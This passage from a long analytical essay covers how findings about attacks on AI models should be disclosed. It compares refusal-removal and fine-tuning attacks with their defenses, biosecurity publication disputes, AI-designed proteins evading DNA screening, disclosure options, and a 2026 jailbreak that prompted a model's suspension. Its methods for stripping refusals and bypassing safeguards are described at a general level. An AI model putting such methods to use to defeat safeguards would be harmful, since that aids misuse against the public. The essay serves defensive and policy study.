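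INSEP had the highest average score, 0.80. Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues had broken with jailbreaks, came second with 0.56, and undefended models averaged 0.47. Against the one-command tool, INSEP cut one model's harm score from 0.85 to 0.17. ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing when the refusal feature is missing, scored worse than no defense on five of the eight models. Truong's method often prevented harmful answers by making the model incoherent.

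These results are encouraging, but INSEP's designers chose the score, and their attacks mostly found the refusal feature with the same kinds of examples that INSEP had trained on. They didn't test an attacker who adapts the search to the defended model, a test that earlier chatbot defenses failed. They also left out fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat.

Leaving out fine-tuning matters because an attacker can choose either method. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including one with ReFAT and four with other defenses, against nine ways of altering them, most of which involved fine-tuning. It tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept only attacks that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model still reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Without this limit,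 one attack reduced a model's accuracy on the knowledge test from 59 percent to 18 percent. Careless fine-tuning can therefore ruin a model, but attackers can avoid this.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. In the first test, a defense called TAR had somewhat reduced the worst harm, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Defenses did better against weak attacks. With careful tuning, one cut a model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker took only 64 training steps and used very few harmful examples. Such a defense might keep a company from accidentally damaging a model while adapting it for its own use, but it won't stop someone who can run the training for longer.

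### Models with less to unlock

Removing refusals gives a user access to what a model already knows, so developers can also limit what it learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword list flagged about 8 percent of the documents from the main stage of training. The strictest filter removed all of them, while another sent some to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

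The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), the models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, had typically failed within several hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a well-funded group could do much more fine-tuning.

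Filtering can also fail without fine-tuning. If a user gives the model a document containing the missing information, the model can use it to answer. Adding Circuit Breakers helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document. Someone who already has the right document may not need much help, but a model can still explain it or combine it with others.

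In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and also used some of it during training to push the model away from learning medicine. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with active suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work better still in even larger models.

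Two million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. The difference from the 300 million tokens in the biology study is probably due to the different tests used. A model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical writing quickly, but needs far more text to answer detailed factual questions. It would be useful to try the suppressed models on the harder test and the biology models on the easier one.

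In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest that companies with hosted models could offer the public a version trained on filtered data and give trusted users a fully capable one. They found that a developer could restore the missing knowledge without retraining from scratch, though this would still be expensive for an attacker. They consider filtering the safer choice while protections added after training remain weak.

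Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Later fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's worrying abilities, but nobody knows how much protection the filter had provided because there was no unfiltered version for comparison. The results from language models may not carry over to biological models.

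Filtering is best suited to preventing misuse that depends on rare knowledge. It does much less to prevent fraud, because a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a phishing email. Erotic role-play, one of the most common uses of uncensored models, also needs little specialized knowledge. For those uses, an open-weight model's main built-in protection is still refusal, which people can remove with the 2024 method or the older method of fine-tuning.

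## What do the biosecurity debates add?

Biologists have argued since at least 2001 over whether to publish work that might help someone start an epidemic. Once a virus's genetic sequence is published, nobody can take it back, and the same is true of an AI model once people have downloaded it. The biologists' disputes are usually about the danger that a reader might misuse the paper and the danger that the microbe might escape from the laboratory that made it. Papers on AI attacks can also be misused, but they carry no risk of accidental infection.

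### Four disputed experiments

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra reported that a mousepox virus they had modified unexpectedly killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, and about half of the mice they had vaccinated. They had been trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but critics feared that a similar change could help smallpox overcome vaccination. The team consulted officials and published the result as a warning. Two immunologists at Ramshaw's university replied that specialists could have predicted the result from earlier papers. If so, a capable attacker would have learned little from this one. The contraceptive never came into use. Researchers in St. Louis later made similar viruses to test treatments, and reported in 2011 that two antiviral drugs together could protect mice.

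In October 2005 two American teams published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and described a live reconstruction of it. The 1918 pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people. The researchers wanted to learn what had made the virus so deadly and how to prepare for another like it. Critics feared it would escape or somebody else would rebuild it from the public sequence. The inventors Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called publication "extremely foolish" in *The New York Times*. A new federal panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, had reviewed the papers and supported publishing them. Later experiments, which required the reconstructed virus, found that vaccination against the 2009 pandemic flu protected mice from the 1918 virus, so many people probably now have some protection too.

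The longest dispute concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo each submitted a paper on altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as substitutes for people. Both teams said knowing which changes let the virus spread this way would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in birds. Critics feared that a pandemic could start if a virus escaped or someone repeated the work.

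In December 2011 the advisory board asked both teams to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. US officials meant to give those details to scientists who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for doing so. The following March, after reading revised manuscripts, the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both came out within months. In 2014, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported using the findings to assess wild strains. The benefit was real but limited, because a change that matters in one strain may do little in another.

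In 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature, from mail-order DNA. The project reportedly cost about $100,000, paid by a company that wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that a safer vaccine was already well advanced (US regulators approved it in 2019) and that publishing the paper drew attention to a way to bring back smallpox. Evans thought this possibility had been obvious since 2002, when other scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By 2025 regulators had not approved the horsepox vaccine.

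There is no public evidence that anyone has used any of these papers in an attack. But biological attacks are so rare that we can conclude little from this. Suppose the papers had doubled the chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1 percent a year to 0.2 percent. The chance of seeing no such attack in 20 years would have fallen only from 98 percent to 96 percent.

### How information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for these disputes in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Bostrom classified such hazards by the harm they do, from arming an enemy to spoiling the end of a film, and also by the form the information takes:

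| Form | What does the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a deadly virus |
| Idea | A general insight that a capable person can develop without details | The thought that a certain kind of weapon is possible |
| Attention | A sign that something already public is worth pursuing | Officials repeatedly naming the attack they fear most |
| Template | A working example to imitate | A small team's success with a modest budget |
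| Signaling | What a statement reveals about the person who makes it | A scientist avoiding a topic for fear of looking like a crank |
| Evocation | A vivid presentation of known facts | A film that stirs someone to act when a dry report would not |

Withholding code or prompts from an attack paper reduces the data hazard but does much less to reduce the idea and attention hazards. The horsepox paper was arguably a template hazard, because specialists already knew most of the methods and the new information was that a few people had made them work.

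The best evidence for attention hazards is a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in April 1999. Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, found it on a computer he bought in Kabul in late 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda then recruited scientists and began to set up a laboratory.

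So public warnings can direct attackers, and al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to invent the story for his own colleagues. But this is a single memo, and it describes general alarm among officials and commentators, which reaches far more people than a technical paper. The alarm may also have misled him about how hard biological weapons are to make, since there is no evidence that al-Qaeda ever produced a usable one. A warning that exaggerates how easy an attack is may be worse than an accurate one, because it attracts people who would otherwise have chosen something else. But it could also lead them to waste years on a method they can't master.

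Saying nothing also has risks. Without public warnings, governments might not have paid for vaccines or for controls on dangerous materials. But people seeking money for defense can often make their case by describing what needs protecting, without ranking the easiest ways to attack it.

### When the most optimistic group decides

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a different problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If several groups can each take an action alone, the group that views it most favorably is the one that acts. Errors in judgment therefore make the action happen more often than it should, even if every group means well.

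Suppose ten laboratories independently discover the same dangerous finding, and publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging publication to be worthwhile. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

With 20 laboratories, the chance that at least one wrongly decides to publish rises to 88 percent. If ten laboratories needed a majority vote to publish, the chance of a wrong decision would drop to about 1 in 7,000.

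The voting figure is far too favorable because it assumes that the ten make their mistakes independently. Scientists in one field have similar training and rewards, so they may all overlook the same danger. If they always made the same mistake, the chance of a mistake would be 10 percent with or without a vote. The other half of the calculation is still useful in practice. A researcher who is inclined to publish, and learns that nine other groups chose not to, should treat their silence as evidence and ask for their reasons.

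Journals can produce the same effect. *Science* rejected the horsepox paper, partly because of the effort a security review would take, and *PLOS ONE* later published it. If an author can try three journals and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is 27 percent. The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block publication, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides and useful papers may never appear.

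*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis and colleagues, argues that security rules for biology deal mainly with materials, which people can lock up, and cope badly with information. It recommends looking for hazards before an experiment starts, comparing how much the results would help good and bad actors, and then handling the information in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. Looking early matters because researchers have fewer options as work goes on. The Canberra team could hardly have planned for its result. The H5N1 teams knew what they were looking for, but the argument over publication still began only after they had found it.

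One of their cases also shows a drawback of secrecy. In 2013 researchers in California announced what they believed was a new botulinum toxin with no antidote, and withheld its genetic sequence. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. Withholding the sequence may have delayed that finding while protecting information of little use to an attacker.

### Safer experiments

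Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani questioned whether the H5N1 experiments were necessary in the first place. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they estimated the danger from accidents alone. Records from American high-security laboratories suggested about two accidental infections for every thousand laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years would therefore have a chance of at least one infection of

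1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Most infections would not spread further, but with a virus that spreads easily, one might start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that researchers should take such a risk only if the benefits are large and nobody can get them more safely. They proposed comparing strains that already exist, studying parts of a virus that can't reproduce by themselves, and working on vaccines against many kinds of flu at once.

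Fouchier replied that general records couldn't be used to judge the risk at his laboratory, which had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He multiplied the chances that each precaution would fail, and calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That figure depends on the precautions failing independently, but in practice a careless or badly run laboratory is likely to get several things wrong together. In 2014 the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it. Lipsitch and Galvani's average may well be too high for the best laboratories, but it is a more believable starting point than Fouchier's figure.

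Kawaoka's defense addressed publication more directly. He considered the work urgent because H5N1 was already circulating and might evolve on its own to spread between people. He also argued that withholding the details wouldn't stop a capable attacker, because enough information was already public. This argument from counterfactual possession supports withholding the details nearly as well, because if specialists could easily fill in the gaps, leaving out the details would have done honest specialists little harm.

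The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, who served on the advisory board during the dispute, gave the best scientific reason for the experiments. With Don Howard and Michael Imperiale, he argued in 2014 that comparing natural strains can show which features occur together, but only changing a virus can show what causes it to spread. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could spread between mammals through the air, and the ferret experiments settled the question. Casadevall's argument is convincing on that question but is a weaker case for publishing every step, because public health officials could act on the answer without being able to repeat the work.

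AI researchers can often follow Lipsitch and Galvani's advice without giving up much. Glarou and Jaggi did so by using medical text in place of dangerous knowledge. Similarly, someone who wants to show that a filter fails can test it on a harmless subject that the developer has blocked for the purpose, so that no published example gives dangerous help.

### Oversight from 2004 to 2026

US policy began with the kinds of experiment that deserve a second look and has gradually moved toward refusing to pay for them.

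| Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report, from a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink | Named seven kinds of experiment for review and proposed the national advisory board |
| 2012 and 2014 | First federal policies on "dual use research of concern" | Required agencies, then universities, to review seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins |
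| October 2014 | Funding pause | Held back new federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | New guidance for pandemic pathogens | Ended the pause and added a review before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Widened the range of research needing review, from May 6, 2025 |
| May 5, 2025 | Executive order | Halted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy |
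| July 20, 2026 | New policy | Bans federal funding for work that leads to any of seven outcomes |

The 2024 policy never had a proper trial. COGR, an association of American research institutions, said it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review. The executive order came one day before the policy was due to take effect. According to the *Implementation Update* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the order took priority over the version of the policy that NIH had prepared. In June 2025 NIH began ending support for such work in some foreign countries and suspending it elsewhere, as the University of Maine told its researchers. The White House had wanted a replacement policy within 120 days, but agencies took more than 14 months.

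The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it resist treatment, that closely match those in the 2012 policy. But the new policy covers every biological agent and forbids funding where the old one required a review. The ban applies when an experiment "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. Another of the outcomes is bringing back an extinct agent, so federal money probably couldn't pay for the 1918 reconstruction today. A new independent body will review borderline projects, and a researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

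The policy treats publication much more lightly. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for such manuscripts, and tells authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. But it counts an information hazard among the serious consequences, so an agency could refuse to fund a project because of what people would learn from it, even if the laboratory were perfectly safe.

Purely computational research remains eligible unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. A White House group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains.

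Even people who wanted stricter rules have criticized the policy's wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute in the United States, reports that Lipsitch thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert who had worked with Lewis on information hazards, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Agencies had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of a ban.

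In late November 2026, researchers were still waiting to learn what the ban would mean in practice. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still described the NIH guidance as pending and the affected projects as paused.

A similar rule would have less effect on AI attack research. An experiment on a pandemic virus needs an expensive laboratory, and usually a grant, so a funder can stop it before the information exists. But a graduate student can find a jailbreak on a laptop in an afternoon. The tuberculosis projects also show that a broad definition can include work that was never close to the worst case.

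### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

The closest parallel to an AI attack paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether freely available AI programs could redesign a dangerous protein so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognized it. These suppliers make DNA to a customer's specification, and the software compares each order with known toxins and pathogens.

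Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft started in 2023 by redesigning ricin, a plant poison. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the intended meaning. Nearly all the first designs passed the suppliers' checks, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When they took a paper on this to a workshop in October 2023, a biosecurity official from the National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

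The team asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle unknown flaws, then organized a repair with DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software. In deciding whom to tell, they included people who could have repeated the experiment within a few hours, since secrecy gave little protection against them. Jacob Beal, who worked on the repair, said that once someone is in the room, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them." The team spent ten months on the repair before sending a patch to DNA suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

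The full study tested four screening systems on more than 75,000 redesigned versions of 72 dangerous proteins. heise online's *Study* reports that the systems sometimes failed to recognize these versions. After the repairs, the systems caught 97 percent of the versions that seemed most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would work. The 97 percent therefore measures how well the screening software recognizes designs that other software rates as likely to work.

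A 3 percent failure rate would be poor protection against jailbreaks, because someone with a few free accounts can make hundreds of attempts. It is better protection in DNA screening, because DNA costs money, suppliers know who their customers are, and a flagged order can lead to questions. But the software catches only what resembles something on its list. According to a comment published by the Science Media Centre, predicting the danger of proteins that people have not yet created is a harder problem for the future.

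Publishing the study raised the problem that had defeated the H5N1 plan in 2012. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. The team then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, to hold the sensitive data and methods. The nonprofit checks each applicant and decides how much to release. *The Tech* reports that *Science* had never used such a system. Anyone can read the main findings, but the details that would help most with evasion are under managed access, which AI researchers are also trying.

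This order worked well because the people who could repair the software learned first, they made most of the repairs before the announcement, and the public still learned that the weakness existed. But it took two years, and a supplier outside the group might have kept trusting faulty software during that time. Outside scientists who want to check the 97 percent figure also need permission, and the nonprofit could refuse someone with a good reason to ask.

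Better software protects only the suppliers that use it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), screening began as a voluntary response to an alarming paper on the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus, with private groups taking the first steps and developing software for suppliers. A new US policy of November 5, 2026 makes screening compulsory for part of the market. Federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers starting in July 2027, and the same rule will apply to DNA-making machines starting in October 2027. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, and NTI urges Congress to extend the rules to other buyers in *New U.S.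 DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

These gaps make it unwise to publish the names of suppliers that fail a test. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. A tester can do this by publishing the overall failure rate and telling each supplier only its own result. The drawback is that honest customers can't avoid the worst suppliers, so someone else, such as a regulator, has to put pressure on them.

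### How close is the comparison?

Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying one field's disclosure rules to another. Some differences between biology and AI favor publishing attacks on AI systems, while others favor withholding them.

The biosecurity cases differ first in how quickly defenders can respond. Suppliers can update screening software in months, much as the developer of a hosted model can change its filters. The defense against a new virus is a vaccine or drug, which usually takes years to develop and then has to reach billions of people. If a vaccine takes five years and the danger would otherwise have stayed hidden for six, then under the earlier formula, publication is better only if more than 83 percent of attackers already have the method. The H5N1 papers therefore resemble attacks on open-weight models, while the screening study resembles an attack on a hosted model whose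 developer can fix the flaw.

The worst outcomes in biology are also far worse than those of most attacks on AI. A pandemic like that of 1918 could kill tens of millions of people, so even a one-in-a-million chance of causing 50 million deaths amounts to 50 expected deaths. A fooled image classifier or a jailbroken chatbot that writes phishing emails can do serious harm, but the harm usually grows with the number of separate crimes. A jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons is the exception because it could contribute to a pandemic, although the user would still need materials and laboratory skill. What an attack helps people do is therefore a better guide to how cautiously to publish it than the fact that it targets AI.

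Far fewer people can alter a virus than can type a prompt. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to make biological weapons failed. When few people have the necessary skill, fewer can misuse a paper, but fewer would have found the method without it. A published biological method therefore gives each capable person more help than a published jailbreak in ordinary language, since large numbers of people are already looking for such jailbreaks. AI could narrow this difference between the two fields by helping less skilled people with laboratory work.

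AI attacks are more worrying than biology experiments in one respect, which is that they are easier to copy. Anyone can paste a prompt or run a program exactly as its author did. A laboratory method often depends on practical skill that scientists learn from one another and can't fully write down, so even an honest laboratory may struggle to repeat a published experiment. Publishing a working program for an AI attack, rather than only describing the idea, therefore adds more risk than publishing a methods section does in biology. A digital protein design is as easy to copy as a prompt, but its user still has to obtain the DNA, usually from a supplier who can refuse the order. The developer of a hosted model can also refuse a request, but nobody can do so when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

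## Can attack findings be shared so that defenders gain more?

A researcher who finds a way to break an AI system has options between publishing everything and saying nothing. She can tell the developer first, delay her paper, publish the results without the code, or put the details under managed access. Each option makes the finding less useful to attackers, but also to some people who would have used it well.

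### The choices between full release and silence

Full release helps people the researcher has never heard of. A small company that built a product on someone else's model gets the warning on the same day as the largest developer, and anybody can check whether the attack works. But full release also puts people at risk if they depend on systems that nobody has repaired yet.

Telling the developer first prevents much of that harm when a repair is possible. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed time. With AI it is often hard to know whom to tell, because one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Suppose, using the earlier invented numbers, that two developers have the same flaw and the finder tells only one. Waiting for that developer's two-week repair before publishing prevents 160 units of harm, because 20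 attackers use the flaw in those weeks instead of 100. But the same 20 attackers also do 20 units of harm a week at the second developer until publication. If the delay lasts more than eight weeks, it allows more harm at the second developer than it prevents at the first. Telling both privately limits the harm to 40 units at each.

In their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared channel that would pass each report to everyone affected. They also wanted developers to promise legal protection to people who test systems in good faith. Without that promise, a tester who jailbreaks a hosted model may be breaking its terms of use and could lose their account or face legal action.

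Delay can also hurt the researcher, since another team may publish first and get the credit. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions, which would let her prove what she knew and when without publishing it. Users lose the chance to protect themselves during the delay. A fixed publication date limits that loss by putting pressure on the developer, as disclosure did with software vendors. For an open-weight model, delay is useful only if somebody will use the time to add defenses, such as a firm that runs the model and can add a filter.

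If a researcher publishes results without code, the public still learns that a weakness exists and how serious it is. Independent researchers lose the most. They can't check the reported success rate or test their defenses against the real attack. They may build a weaker version of the attack, see a defense stop it, and wrongly report that the defense works. A large company can often get the code by asking, or can assign an engineer to rebuild it, but a doctoral student at a little-known university may be unable to do either.

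Managed access is meant to help that student. It worked for the DNA-screening study by Wittmann and colleagues, where a nonprofit decides who may see the details. But someone has to pay for checking applicants, and those without a well-known employer are the hardest to check. The gatekeeper also needs to be independent of the company whose product failed, or it may refuse applications from critics.

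Keeping an attack completely secret leaves outsiders without a warning. Other researchers may waste months rediscovering it, customers can't ask about it, and outsiders can't tell a company with no known flaws from one that has kept them quiet. Complete secrecy makes the most sense when an attack would give attackers a lot of extra help, few others would find it, and nobody can fix the flaw it exploits. Few jailbreaks meet all three conditions, but some attacks on open-weight models with dangerous biological knowledge might.

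### What researchers do

Many researchers discuss misuse in their papers without doing much to prevent it. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about programs that use language models to break into computers. Most of these papers concern attacks on ordinary systems, so they are closer to the offensive security tools that Litvak studied than to papers on jailbreaks. But the researchers faced the same decision about release, and in nine of the papers they bypassed a model's safeguards to make the program work.

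Of the 54 papers, 31 mentioned that people could misuse the work, but only 8 reported a specific countermeasure, and one of those 8 wasn't among the 31. Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as specific if the researchers reported a flaw or bypass to whoever could fix it, restricted the code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice about AI attackers in particular. Another 9 papers gave only general advice, such as hardening systems. By contrast, 49 papers described how the researchers had kept the program from causing damage in their experiments, for example by running it on an isolated network.

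Researchers released the code for 21 papers, and for another six they printed the program's prompts without the code. In only four papers, researchers said they had withheld code or limited access to it for security reasons. Of the 27 papers with released code or prompts, 19 mentioned misuse, compared with 12 of the other 27. Mentioning possible harm is therefore a poor sign that researchers held anything back.

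None of the nine papers in which researchers bypassed safeguards reported telling the model's developer about the bypass. Three papers did describe researchers contacting a developer about dangerous abilities they had seen. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to treat a bypass as a step needed for the experiment rather than a finding. Their study covers only what the papers report, so some researchers may have told the developer without mentioning it. That omission would still leave other researchers without an example to follow.

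Most of these papers predate the main security conferences' current rules. All six conferences in the study now reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. It asks authors to weigh harms against benefits and to describe how they reduced the harms or which ones remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm. They want conferences to ask how authors released their work and what they did for defenders. They also call for a common practice of reporting bypasses to model developers early enough that the developers can respond before the method becomes widely known.

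### The MLCommons rules

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has written down what it releases and why. It published the first full version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Keeping the attacks secret was only one of its decisions.

| Material | Published | Held back for authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | Overall grade, and how much safety falls under attack | Results by type of harm or type of attack |
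| Results for all models together | Results by type of harm and by type of attack | |
| The attacks | Broad categories | Names, prompts and code |
| The automated judge | Stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | Component models, prompts and thresholds |

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also asked whether attackers lacked information or materials, since a better description of the weakness helps attackers less if they lack materials. For weapons capable of mass casualties, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all tested models.

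The rules led MLCommons to a different decision on material about child sexual abuse. Although this content has no lawful use, MLCommons plans to publish each model's results once it can attach margins of error. Child-safety experts told it that the results would help organizations that respond to abuse. For now it withholds each model's results for every type of harm. They aren't accurate enough, because the automated judge makes too many mistakes and the benchmark has only 24 original requests for each type. A wrong result could lead abusers to a weak model or lead a charity to trust one.

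Developers get notice but have little power to stop publication. A developer could refuse only if its license prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight models had such a license. Outsiders have to take a lot on trust. For example, three models became safer under attack, and an independent researcher would need the prompts to find out why. Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the attack code, by a member of MLCommons. An outside auditor would be more convincing, and the rules allow for one.

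### Withholding code when AI can write it

In a 2026 paper, the UK AI Security Institute withheld the code for an attack and checked that engineers could not easily rebuild the method. Few authors run such a check, and withholding code now protects much less than it did when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an AI system that turned 30 published jailbreak papers into working code, taking 28 minutes per paper on average. The system could consult the original code for 22 of the papers but had only the text for the other eight. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded almost exactly as often as the papers had reported. Individual attacks ranged from 16 percentage points below the reported rate to 20 above, but only two fell short by more than 10 points. The system used commercial models from 2025, and coding models have improved since.

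The result applies to papers that describe their method fully, as academic papers are meant to so that others can repeat the work. The sample included only papers that had used one of two standard benchmarks. The result doesn't show that an AI system can fill in a step the author deliberately left out. An author who wants to withhold a method now has to remove details from the text as well as the code, and should test whether a current coding agent, as well as engineers, can reproduce the method from what remains. Removing those details makes the paper less useful to honest readers, and some journals may reject it as too vague.

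Withholding code also hinders independent researchers less than it used to, since the doctoral student can rebuild a fully described attack in half an hour too. Fang and colleagues built the system for testers, who previously had to add each new attack to their benchmarks by hand, often weeks or months after publication. Whether to release code therefore matters less than before, and how much to explain matters more. For an attack on a hosted model, that favors fixing the flaw before publishing any useful description. If people can turn the description into working code within the hour, publishing the idea now and the code later no longer gives the developer much time to fix the flaw.

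### A private report that shut down a model

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable public models, went offline for more than two weeks because of a privately reported finding. Anthropic had released the model on June 9. The same day, it gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

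Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of June 11 to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn reported in *'Fix this code'* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to the White House, and that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

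Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Late that afternoon the government imposed export controls that barred every foreign national from using the models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

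The formal order didn't explain the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, but the government's reasons came out in other ways. CyberScoop reported that officials had concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had identified the jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) has the fullest version of this account. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the government was also concerned that China might have had access to Mythos.

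Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, had turned up only minor, already known flaws, and gave no more help than other public models did. It warned that withdrawing a model over every such finding would stop nearly all new releases, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process based on technical facts.

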